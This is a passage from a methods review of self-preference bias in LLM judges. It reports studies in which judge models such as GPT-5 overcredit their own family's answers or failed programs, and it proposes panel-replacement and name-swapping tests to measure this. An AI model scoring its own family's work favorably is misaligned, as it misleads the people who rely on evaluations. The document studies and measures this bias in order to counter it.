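Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest identifying the smallest result that would change a practical decision. On a leaderboard, that is the smallest effect that would change the order of two candidates. For researchers with no practical limit to go by, Lakens suggests falling back on the smallest effect the study can reliably detect. That would be a poor choice here, because in a small study that limit could allow a lot of favoritism.

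Awuni and colleagues compare their lift of 6.7 points with the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, where the median gap between neighboring models was 1.09 points. Suppose we use 1.09 as the tolerance and assume that the whole lift is favoritism and the other judges are impartial. Dividing the lift and its interval by the number of judges gives the effect on an averaging panel:

| Judges | Surviving favoritism in points (95% interval) | Result at a tolerance of 1.09 |
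|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.23 (1.77 to 2.80) | Too large |
| 5 | 1.34 (1.06 to 1.68) | Undecided |
| 9 | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) | Tolerable |

The nine-judge panel passes even though its favoritism is clearly above zero. But in a pairwise comparison, the gap changes by twice the favoritism, so protecting a gap of 1.09 points requires a tolerance of about 0.55. At that tolerance, the nine-judge panel also fails.

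These results only illustrate the method, because the two scales differ. AlpacaEval reports win rates against a fixed baseline model, adjusted for answer length, while the lift compares judges' support in contests among four families. Awuni and colleagues caution that the comparison gives only a sense of magnitude. A real test should base its tolerance on the gaps between candidates on its own benchmark, measured in the same units as the favoritism.

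## Comparing panels with and without the favored family

The central test compares how three arms judge the same answers: the favored family's judge alone, a mixed panel that includes this judge (the seated panel), and the same panel without it (the empty-seat panel). Because a smaller panel can behave differently even if every judge is impartial, the test also needs a fourth arm, in which an unrelated judge of similar accuracy replaces the family's judge (the replacement panel).

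### The four arms

The experimenter can collect each judge's verdicts once and combine them in different ways, so running all four arms requires only one more judge than running a single panel: the replacement judge.

| Comparison | What changes | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Family's judge alone and seated panel | Other judges join | How far the panel reduces all errors in the family's favor, including honest mistakes |
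| Seated and empty-seat panels | The family's judge leaves | What this judge adds, mixed with the effect of panel size |
| Seated and replacement panels | Who holds the seat | What this judge adds at a fixed panel size |
| Empty-seat and replacement panels | An unrelated judge joins | The effect of panel size, without the family's judge |

The replacement may be stricter or more lenient than the family's judge, which would change every candidate's score. To remove that effect, the experimenter compares the change for the family's candidate with the change for unrelated candidates. If S is the panel's score, f is the family's candidate and o is the average of the unrelated ones, the surviving favoritism is

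$$F = \left[S_{\text{seated}}(f) - S_{\text{replaced}}(f)\right] - \left[S_{\text{seated}}(o) - S_{\text{replaced}}(o)\right]$$

Suppose Alder Large gives Alder Small a 7 and Birch a 6, and two other judges give both answers a 6. The panel averages 6.33 for Alder Small and 6 for Birch. If a strict judge replaces Alder Large and gives both answers a 5, both averages fall to 5.67. Alder Small loses 0.67 points and Birch loses 0.33, so F is 0.33, a third of the one-point bonus.

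The experimenter should choose a replacement judge that matches the original judge's accuracy on answers from unrelated candidates. Favoritism makes a judge less accurate about its own family, so matching accuracy on all answers would select a weaker replacement. Averaging results over several replacements also helps, because any single judge has its own preferences.

Removing a judge without replacing it is especially awkward under majority voting, because the remaining judges can tie. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about office documents, held out each of its three judges in turn. Each time, the other two disagreed on a meaningful share of cases, which the third vote had decided. The smaller panel needs a tie rule to reach a verdict on those cases, and the choice of rule can change the result as much as the judge's favoritism does.

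None of these comparisons detects a preference that all the judges share, because it affects the score whichever models are on the panel. Detecting it requires an answer key or human ratings.

### The original jury experiment

Verga and colleagues could compare their judges' scores with human labels. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three fairly small models from different developers. Six models answered questions that required several searches, drawn from the HotPotQA and Bamboogle datasets. For each of the six, the researchers subtracted its accuracy according to human annotators from its accuracy according to a judge. A judge that is equally lenient with all six models has the same difference for each, so the researchers used the standard deviation of the differences to measure bias.

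The panel had the smallest spread, at 2.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 had the largest, at 6.1. On Bamboogle, each candidate that was also a judge got its most inflated score from itself. The panel's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was slightly below that of the best single judge on both Bamboogle (0.896 versus 0.898 for Haiku) and HotPotQA (0.871 versus 0.886 for Command R), so better accuracy alone doesn't explain the panel's smaller spread.

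However, the spread includes favoritism and every other error that affects one candidate more than another, such as a judge marking down a particular answer format. Averaging three judges with equally large, independent errors would reduce the spread by 42% even if none of them showed favoritism. The samples were also small. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so 2.2 points corresponds to about three answers per candidate.

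The study's other evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. As the only judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. The panel's ranking was closer to the human one. But the panel used a different OpenAI model instead of GPT-4, so the comparison changes both the OpenAI judge and the number of judges. Verga and colleagues did not test the panel with one judge removed, so their results support mixed panels but don't show how much favoritism each judge contributes.

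### GPT-5 on a five-family committee

Pombal and colleagues compared individual judges with a panel, using tasks that a program can check. The largest judge from each of five families voted on whether an answer met each criterion, and the majority decided. The table shows each judge's overcredit ratio when judging alone and the panel's ratio for the same model's failed answers.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, committee | IFEval, alone | IFEval, committee |
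|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell clearly for every model except Qwen, whose small increase could be due to chance. GPT-5's ratio was still 4.18 (95% interval 3.64 to 4.69), so the committee remained far more likely to pass GPT-5's failures than those of unrelated models. On IFEval, the changes were small, and the intervals for all five included zero. GPT-5's ratio fell by 0.37, with an interval from a decrease of 1.49 to an increase of 0.69.

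Llama and Gemma wrote weaker programs, whose faults are easier to find, so their ratios below 1 don't mean that the committee was prejudiced against them. Only about a third of their failed tests came from hard-to-judge programs, compared with about two thirds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Gemma's ratio is below 1 because it divides the committee's error rate on Gemma's obvious failures by its error rate on a mix that includes GPT-5's subtle ones. When Gemma judged alone, its ratio was near 1 because it wrongly passed about half of all failed tests, whoever wrote the program.

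An impartial committee could therefore have a ratio well below 1 for a weak programmer and well above 1 for a strong one. So the right target for GPT-5's programs is the ratio the committee would have if an unrelated judge replaced GPT-5, rather than 1.

The fall from 20.15 to 4.18 may also exaggerate how much the committee helped, because the ratio drops if its denominator, the rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failed tests, rises. GPT-5 alone had a rate of only 1.9%. The committee's rate was probably higher, since it includes Gemma and Llama, which passed 51% and 58% of the unrelated failures they judged.

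If the five judges erred independently at their average published rates, a majority would pass about 8% of unrelated models' failed tests. A ratio of 4.18 would then mean that the committee passed about 34% of GPT-5's failed tests, only slightly less than the 38% that GPT-5 passed when judging alone. The difference between GPT-5 and unrelated models would have fallen from 36 points to about 26, a much smaller improvement than the ratios suggest. These figures are rough because the judges' errors are not independent, but they show why the committee's raw error rates need to appear alongside the ratio.

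The same calculation can estimate how much GPT-5's own vote could matter. Whenever Gemma and Llama both pass a faulty program, one more vote makes a majority. If GPT-5's error rate rises from 1.9% to the 38% it has on its own programs, and the other four judges stay at their usual rates, the committee's error rate rises from 8% to 20%, a ratio of about 2.5. On these assumptions, one biased vote could produce a large ratio, but reaching 4.18 would also require the other judges to miss faults in GPT-5's programs more often than usual.

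Pombal and colleagues don't report results for a committee without GPT-5, which is the only way to separate the effect of GPT-5's vote from the effect of errors that the other judges share. On HealthBench, they do remove families from the panel that sets the standard, but this changes how they measure favoritism and leaves the tested committee the same. They could test a committee without GPT-5 with no new judging, because all twelve judges in the study already assessed every program.

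The replacement panel is harder to assemble from those twelve. GPT-5 was 97% accurate on LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet, at 95%, is already on the panel, and gpt-oss-120B belongs to GPT-5's family. That leaves Claude Haiku, at 92%, which would give the Claude family two of the five seats. That panel could still test the committee's treatment of GPT-5, but it would be a poor way to rank Claude's programs.

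### A regression on committee composition

Pombal and colleagues also examined what makes a committee less partial. They listed all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges from the twelve, and ran a regression on the number of judges, the number of families and the judges' average accuracy. They conclude that committees reduce self-preference mainly by including high-quality judges and, to a lesser extent, by including more families.

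The regression can't support that conclusion, because its outcome is the average of the members' individual overcredit ratios, and no committee actually votes. For example, a committee of GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B gets a value of 10.59 on LiveCodeBench, the average of their individual ratios, 20.15 and 1.03, regardless of how the two would have voted together. The regression can therefore be used to identify which judges are partial by themselves, but not to test whether combining them reduces favoritism.

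The coefficients link higher average accuracy to more self-preference, not less, on both benchmarks. When accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, the average ratio is higher by about 1.8 on LiveCodeBench and by 0.22 to 0.25 on IFEval. GPT-5 helps explain this, since it is the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and has by far the highest ratio. The number of families has a small positive coefficient on IFEval and no clear relationship with the ratio on LiveCodeBench.

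The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they were calculated as if the 2,497 committees were separate observations, when all of them are drawn from the same twelve judges. Removing GPT-5 from the pool could change the results substantially.

Accurate judges may still improve a panel by outvoting a biased member. Testing this would require using each panel's majority verdict as the outcome, and the most informative comparisons would be between panels that differ by only one judge.

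### Changed outcomes in a four-family panel

Awuni and colleagues did change the membership of a panel and recorded what happened to its verdicts. Their reference panel had one judge from each of the four families. They report how many pairwise outcomes differed from it under other panels:

| Panel compared with the reference | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| One judge shares a family with one candidate | 18.5% |
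| One family removed | 2.2% to 13.4%, depending on the family |
| Qwen judge only | 22.1% |
| Gemma judge only | 58.3% |

Awuni and colleagues describe the panel behind the 18.5% figure in one sentence, which doesn't give the number of judges or the family each came from. The 95% interval, from 16.4% to 20.8%, is what we would expect from 1,164 outcomes, one for each prompt and pair of families. About 215 of those would have changed. The comparison still shows that the two panels often disagreed, and that one of them was more closely tied to one candidate than to the other.

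In a contest between Gemma and Qwen, the reference panel includes the judges of both families, so it doesn't leave out the favored family either. It balances the two families' preferences without removing them.

The second row of the table is closer to the central test, but it covers all six pairs of families, and each family is a candidate in only three. In the other three pairs, neither candidate came from the removed judge's family, so same-family preference can't explain any outcomes that changed. Those changes could have come from the judge's other preferences, its tendency to pick the first answer, or the loss of a fourth vote that had made a tie.

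A count of changes also doesn't show their direction. If removing Alder's judge turns 12 of 100 contests against Alder and 7 in its favor, 19 outcomes have changed but Alder's net loss is only 5. To measure favoritism, the experimenter needs to know both the net change and how much the outcomes would change if one unrelated judge replaced another.

### A calculation for Gemma's seat

The average support that Awuni and colleagues report allows a direct estimate of one judge's effect. Gemma's answers got support of 0.543 from Gemma's judge and 0.459 on average from the other three. The average over all four judges is

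$$\frac{0.543 + 3(0.459)}{4} = 0.480$$

Gemma's judge therefore raises support for Gemma's answers by 2.1 percentage points, a quarter of the judge's lift. The gap between Gemma and its opponents changes by twice as much.

Those 2.1 points may not be surviving favoritism, because each of Gemma's opponents also has a judge on the panel. Suppose that every judge favors only its own family, and that all four do so by the same amount. A lift of 8.4 points then implies that each judge gives its own family a bonus of 6.3 points, and that an impartial judge would give Gemma's answers 0.480, the same as the four-judge panel does. Under this assumption, the preferences of Gemma's judge and its opponents' judges cancel, and removing Gemma's judge would introduce a bias against Gemma.

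In a ranking where every family has a judge, an experimenter should therefore exclude the judges from both candidates' families in each contest. Awuni and colleagues' design allows this because two of the four judges are unrelated to the candidates in any pair. Comparing those two judges' verdicts with the full panel's would show whether the family preferences cancel out.

### Dropping each model's own judge from a medical ranking

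A similar calculation shows that one seat in eight can change a ranking. Ansari and colleagues publish each model's mean rank over all eight judges as well as its Answer Rank Bias, D. If M is the mean rank over all eight, the mean rank from the other seven is

$$M_{\text{others}} = M + \frac{D}{8}$$

| Model | Mean rank, all eight judges | Bias of its own judge | Mean rank without its own judge |
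|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 4.71 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 7.03 |

Ansari and colleagues do not report the last column, which is calculated from the published figures. With all eight judges, Sol ranks fourth, just ahead of Sonnet. When each model's own judge is excluded, Sonnet moves ahead of Sol by 0.20 positions, and Sol is almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other models keep their order, either because they are too far apart or because their own judges favor them by similar amounts.

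This calculation leaves some favoritism in place because Sol's seven remaining judges include Terra, and Sonnet's include Opus. Judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 positions closer to first than unrelated judges did, and each family has two of the eight seats. Together, those two seats improve the family's mean rank by about 0.32 positions on average, compared with 0.15 for a model's own judge. Dropping only a model's own judge would therefore remove about half of the family's advantage.

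Recusing Sol's judge only from Sol's own answers also leaves it ranking Sol's rivals. When a judge moves its own answer up almost three places, it pushes the other seven answers down by an average of 0.42 places each, and this partial recusal doesn't remove that penalty. Leaving the judge's seat empty does, because the judge no longer ranks any answers.

Brueckner and colleagues found a case where this penalty may have been large. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of their three judges to rank Sol first, and it did so because it gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other two judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. Opus averages 7.61 over the three judges and 8.22 without Sol. Sol was the strictest judge overall, which explains some of the difference. Recusing Sol only from judging its own work would not change the low score it gave Opus.

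### Benchmarks that removed the related judge

Several recent benchmarks report scores recalculated without the judge from each candidate's own model family. In most of them, the rankings changed little, even when individual judges showed some favoritism.

In *Re-Search*, each of the three judges rated its own family's model 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. This would raise each family's average on the three-judge panel by 0.06 to 0.11 points. Leaving out the related judge did not change the order of the models. It changed the study's main result by at most 0.08 points. That result is how much a model's score improves when the model is told the name of the idea it is looking for. Favoritism should have little effect on it, because it compares two scores for the same model and a constant bonus cancels out.

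*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) scored descriptions of imaginary creatures by how many of ten biological features differed from those of Earth animals. The judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT models, and four of the ten candidates came from the same developers. Removing the judge from a candidate's own developer did not lower the rank of any of the four, though some should have dropped if the judges had been favoring their own families. Each judge made ten yes/no decisions using explicit rules, and the three agreed closely, which left little room for any one judge to change a score.

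*VibeVideoBench* (2026), which tests agents that make videos by writing code, shows how removing a candidate's own judge can mislead when the scores aren't corrected for the missing judge. It used three sets of judgments, two from Gemini models and one from GPT-5.6 Sol. In two of the three sets, the judge favored its own model by about a sixth of a point. Removing each candidate's own judge changed the ranking only by swapping the last two candidates, which had been 0.008 points apart.

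The benchmark then excluded judges from a candidate's own family when scoring that candidate. Without an adjustment for how lenient each judge was, Claude Opus overtook GPT-6 Astra. This happened because the GPT judge was lenient toward everyone, not because it favored Astra. It scored every candidate 0.14 points above the three-judge average, so any candidate that lost this judge would have dropped by about 0.07 points. With the adjustment, Astra stayed ahead.

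*DistressBench* addressed the same problem with a control group. It rescored each candidate without the judge from its own developer, and used candidates from developers with no judge on the panel to estimate the effect of dropping any judge. It found that candidates did not gain materially from having their own developer's judge on the panel. A panel of three entirely different judges also produced almost the same ranking (correlation 0.996). This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the particular judges chosen, although it can't rule out a preference that both panels share.

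*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested for favoritism with a regression instead of removing judges. Its Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. The candidates' ranking stayed broadly the same after adjusting for this.

An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence against favoritism than a small change in scores. If candidates are far apart, a panel can give one of them a large undeserved bonus without changing the order, and the same bonus could decide the ranking if a closer candidate is added. These benchmarks suggest that a related judge seldom overturns a ranking by itself, but they don't establish that its effect on the scores is within a tolerance chosen in advance.

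### Panels that must agree unanimously

Removing a judge without replacing it gives a different kind of result when every judge has a veto. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested panels of one to six open models that decided whether to accept model-written database queries. A panel accepted a query only if every judge called it correct. To check whether each query was actually correct, the researchers ran it on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query.

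Under this rule, adding a judge can never increase the number of accepted queries. A biased judge can help its own family's queries only by failing to veto them. Suppose the other judges wrongly accept 20 of Alder's bad queries. An impartial extra judge might veto 12 of them, while Alder's judge vetoes only 4. The panel accepts 16 bad queries with Alder's judge and 20 without it, so adding that judge seems to make the panel stricter. The favoritism is visible only when Alder's judge is replaced with the impartial one, because the panel then accepts just 8.

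Ullah and Serwadda's evaluation compares all panels with those that exclude the model that wrote the query. They found that letting a model judge its own queries worked well for the strongest models but not for weaker ones. CodeLlama 34B, for example, could barely tell its own correct queries from its incorrect ones. They measured accuracy as the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted, so a judge could score low because it is biased or because it can't read the query properly.

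Excluding only the model that wrote a query also left other models from its family on some panels. Two of the six judges were gpt-oss models of different sizes, so a panel without the larger one could still include the smaller one. The best models answered almost all 82 questions correctly, which left few incorrect queries on which they could have shown favoritism.

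## Swapping or hiding the author's name

Researchers can deal with a judge's favoritism toward its own family by removing it from the panel, but it is easier to keep the judge and hide who wrote each answer. Hiding the author helps only if the favoritism comes from the author's name and not from the answer itself. An experimenter can test this by changing the stated author while leaving the text alone.

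### Crossing the true author with the stated author

The usual design has four conditions. A judge scores its own answers and another model's answers, and it sees each answer once with a label that attributes it to the judge and once with a label that attributes it to another model. Half of the labels are false. Suppose Alder Large gives these average scores:

| | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
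|---|---|---|
| Alder Large's answers | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Birch's answers | 6.6 | 6.0 |

- **The label effect** is the average difference between the columns, 0.6 points here. Each row compares the same answers under two labels, so nobody has to estimate their quality.
- **The author effect** is the average difference between the rows, 0.4 points here. It mixes any preference for something in Alder Large's text with any real difference in quality.
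- **The interaction** is the label's effect on the judge's own answers minus its effect on the other model's answers. It is zero here. If the "own" label had added 0.6 points to Alder Large's answers but only 0.1 to Birch's, the interaction would be 0.5. The judge would then seem to discount a claim of authorship that doesn't fit the text.

Scoring the same answers without any label gives a baseline that shows whether the judge raises scores for answers labeled as its own, lowers scores for answers labeled as another model's, or does both.

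### Story ideas under true and false labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, applied this design to material whose writing style could not reveal its author. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. In each of 30 runs, each model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for a single story, but did not write the story. All ten models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models' preferences were still recognizable, as a simple classifier matched 50.7% of the selections to the right model, compared with 10% by chance.

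Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore used a regression that accounts for each judge's generosity and the strength of each model's selections. With all ten judges, the self-preference coefficient was +0.181 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). Excluding Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 reduced it to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

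Those two judges barely distinguished between the selections. On every quality, each put at least 81% of its ratings on two neighboring scores. A judge like this can distort the regression. If it gives everything a 6 and its own selections are weaker than average, the regression predicts lower scores for them, and the difference shows up as self-preference.

Chae and colleagues therefore had a good reason to exclude the two judges, but the near-zero estimate depends on that exclusion. They also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the strength of self-preference vary from judge to judge. The average stayed at 0.181, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes both zero and a substantial preference. The judges varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so even an average near zero wouldn't mean that each judge was impartial.

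For the labeled test, the researchers paired a judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost the same without labels. Each judge had 40 pairs. The prompt then described a selection either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". The average scores were:

| | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 |
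| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label effect was 0.43 points, and the interaction was close to zero, so a false label changed scores about as much as a true one. The author effect was 0.02, but the pairing guaranteed it would be small. If a judge had overrated its own selections by half a point, the researchers would have paired them with selections that were half a point better. Only the test without labels can show whether judges prefer their own selections.

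All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by between 0.19 and 0.65 points. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised scores for "own" selections and lowered scores for "other" ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised "own" scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" scores more.

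Rating 20 sentences as material for a story is an unusual task, and because it has no right answer, a label may sway the judge more. The design also deliberately removes writing style, so finding no self-preference without labels is weak evidence that judges would show none when rating ordinary answers.

A replication with research proposals found a smaller label effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 first rewrote all 90 proposals in a uniform style. The "own" label then raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a 10-point scale, about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story ideas. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.116 points. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that in coding and tool-use tasks, telling a model it had written something did not by itself make its ratings more lenient.

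### Real names carry reputations

In the medical study, judges favored their own answers slightly less when they were told which model wrote each answer, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of their questions, labeling each of the eight answers with the model that wrote it. The average bias toward a judge's own answers fell from 1.24 positions with names hidden to 1.15 with names shown, a drop of 0.094 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). The bias fell for seven of the eight judges, but only Claude Opus 5's change remained significant after a correction for testing eight judges.

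This is consistent with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, because a real name differs from a self/other label. The judge has to identify the name as its own, and the name also carries a reputation. If judges associate the name Claude Opus with good answers, they may all rank its answers higher when they see it. Ansari and colleagues' measure compares the judges with one another, so a shift that they all share cancels out.

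The measured bias can even fall when judges see names. Opus already ranked its own answers first almost every time, so a name that impressed all the judges could only bring the others' rankings closer to Opus's. Whether this happened is unknown, but a small change in self-preference could hide a larger effect of names on the ranking. The test also used only true names, so the effect of a name can't be separated from the effect of the answer.

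Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, separated the two by swapping real names. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts. All three then judged the posts without names, with true names, and with two sets of false names, so that every post appeared under every name.

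The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Without names, Gemini favored itself, choosing its own post as the best 45% of the time. With true names, it did so only 11% of the time, which made it look self-critical. When ChatGPT's posts carried the name Claude, Gemini chose them 61% of the time. False names moved the choice of best post by up to 50 percentage points and the quality ratings by up to 12. These sizes are rough because the study used only ten titles and ran no significance tests.

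In a larger test, names affected newer judges' scores much less. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename in the prompt, for example to "Document_from_Claude". Compared with the two rival families' names, a judge's own family name changed the score by −0.099 points for Claude, −0.037 for GPT and +0.046 for Gemini.

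Each of these figures mixes self-preference with the reputations of the three names. Reputations cancel in the average over all three judges, just as candidate strength does in a complete grid. That average is −0.03, so judges gave no overall advantage to their own names. Effects on single documents could still be large. For example, Claude's name lowered the Claude judge's score for a book excerpt by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75.

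Popov also tested 90 texts by models from the same three families, which allows a comparison between the effects of text and name. The middle column below shows how far each judge's score for its own family's unnamed texts exceeded the score predicted from how high it usually scores and how strong the texts are overall. The last column shows how much its own family's name added to its scores for those texts, compared with the rivals' names.

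| Judge | Preference for its family's unnamed texts | Effect of its family's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.338 | +0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.281 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.551 | +0.157 |

The text affected the GPT and Gemini judges' scores far more than the author's name did. The Claude judge marked its own family's texts down, and the Claude name made no clear difference to its scores.

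### Rewriting the answer

Relabeling can't remove a preference for the way an answer is written. Rewriting might, but it changes what the judge is assessing.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had judges compare their own answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages with a rival's. The researchers looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. When an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, judges picked the right answer more often in these cases. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's rose from 28.8% to 32.2%.

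A heavier rewrite had the opposite effect. When each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng concluded that, once the styles matched, judges chose the answer they agreed with. This is a mistake rather than favoritism, like Alder Large's geometry error.

The same problem affects the cases without any rewriting. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control-answer method to the same reading questions. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often than for the controls. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B voted for their own wrong answers less often than for the controls, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. If the synonyms made these two judges more accurate, it was probably not by removing self-preference.

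Mahbub and Feng checked in two ways whether the edits made the answers worse. Judges changed their verdicts much less when the edited answer came from another model. Thirty annotators also made 2,500 blind comparisons between edited and original answers and showed no preference for either version. The edits may still discourage judges from choosing their own answers when those are right. Across all cases with one right answer, accuracy fell for three of nine judges, by as much as 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

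A full paraphrase carries more risk, because it can correct a mistake, drop an important qualification or make a clumsy answer fluent. Tests can catch some of these changes in programs. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle code and discarded the 2% of programs whose output changed. No such test exists for a summary or medical advice.

The experimenter can instead measure the same-family lift before and after rewriting. The judges all see the same rewritten answer, so a change in quality should move their scores in roughly the same direction. If the lift shrinks, the family's judge was probably responding to the original style. The rewriting model should come from a family with no judge or candidate in the test, because it may leave its own style on every answer. In Chae and colleagues' replication, the model that rewrote the proposals came from the same family as one judge, Claude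 Opus 4.7.

### Running the swap on a whole panel

If each judge knows only which answers are its own, averaging across the panel dilutes the effect of the self/other labels, as it would any other boost from one judge. Chae and colleagues measured a label effect of 0.43 points, so a candidate whose own model is one of three judges would gain about 0.14 points over a candidate with no judge on the panel. But every judge sees a real name, so averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a reputation that all of them share.

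Hiding names is a sensible precaution because it removes both effects. But it leaves any favoritism that the text triggers, which was nearly all of the bias in the medical rankings, so it doesn't replace comparing panels with and without the family's judge.

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, tested a whole panel with names visible and hidden. Twelve models scored one another's answers to 420 questions under both conditions, with the answers in random order. For each candidate $c$, the effect of showing names is

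$$\Delta_c = P_c^{\text{named}} - P_c^{\text{hidden}}$$

where P is the average score from the other eleven models. Names raised some candidates' scores and lowered others'. Because this measure leaves out each model's score for itself, it captures reputation and not self-preference.

A full swap can measure both:

1. Collect the answers once, and remove filenames, signatures and any other mention of the author.
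2. Have every judge score every answer without a name, and then under each family's name in turn. Use a separate conversation each time.
3. For each judge $j$ and family name $f$, subtract the average unnamed score from the average named score. Call the difference $E_j(f)$.
4. Average $E_j(f)$ over the judges to get the name's effect on the panel's score.
5. Compare the name's effect on the family's own judge with its effect on the others:

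$$E_f(f) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq f} E_j(f)$$

The last figure is the extra credit a judge gives to its own family's name, beyond what the other judges also give that name for its reputation. The experimenter can also run the seated and replacement panels twice, once with true names and once without names. The difference in remaining favoritism is the amount that hiding names removes.

The test should present names the same way the real evaluation does. In a small check by Popov on one document, Claude's name raised the Claude judge's score by 0.69 points when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file in a different setup.

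If judges discuss their verdicts before voting, the experimenter has to hide the names on the verdicts as well. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied models that answered questions and then revised their answers after seeing a peer's. When a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters disagreed with its peer on a set of exam questions, it was 61 percentage points more likely to adopt the peer's answer than to keep its own. Removing the "self" and "peer" markers reduced the difference to 2 points. Across the models studied, undue deference to a peer was more common than undue attachment to one's own answer. On a panel that deliberates, such deference could spread one biased judge's verdict to the others.

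## Testing self-recognition and familiarity as causes

Researchers have proposed two main ways an answer's text could cause favoritism when the judge isn't told who wrote it. The judge might recognize its own writing and reward it for that reason. Or it might favor text that it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. This usually includes its own answers, because a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability.

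How well a panel reduces favoritism depends on the cause. Only one judge can correctly recognize an answer as its own, so self-recognition should bias only that judge, and the others dilute the effect. Familiarity could bias several judges, because developers train their models on much of the same text. An answer that is predictable to Alder Large may also be predictable to Birch's judge, and in that case replacing Alder Large would remove only part of the favoritism. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a guide to common failures of model judging, warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias even under the standard precaution of reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the competition.

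The two explanations also predict different treatment of other models in the judge's family. A judge that rewards only its own text should favor another family member's text only if it mistakes that text for its own. If judges instead reward predictable text, they should favor their family even without this mistake, because models with similar training should find each other's answers easy to predict.

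### Asking a judge what it wrote

The idea that recognition drives preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles, each of which also had a summary by a person. They then tested recognition in two ways:

- **Pairs.** The judge sees its own summary and someone else's, and says which one it wrote. Guessing gives 50%.
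- **Single texts.** The judge sees one summary and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it.

Each test had a matching quality question, in which the judge chose the better summary of a pair or rated a single summary from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from those of the two GPT models. When the models were shown one text at a time and asked whether they had written it, GPT-4 hardly ever answered yes, even for its own summaries, while the other two tended to answer yes regardless of who wrote the text.

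Habits like these make raw accuracy misleading. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, single Python programs, a third of which were the judge's own. A judge that always says no would be right 66.7% of the time. They therefore report balanced accuracy:

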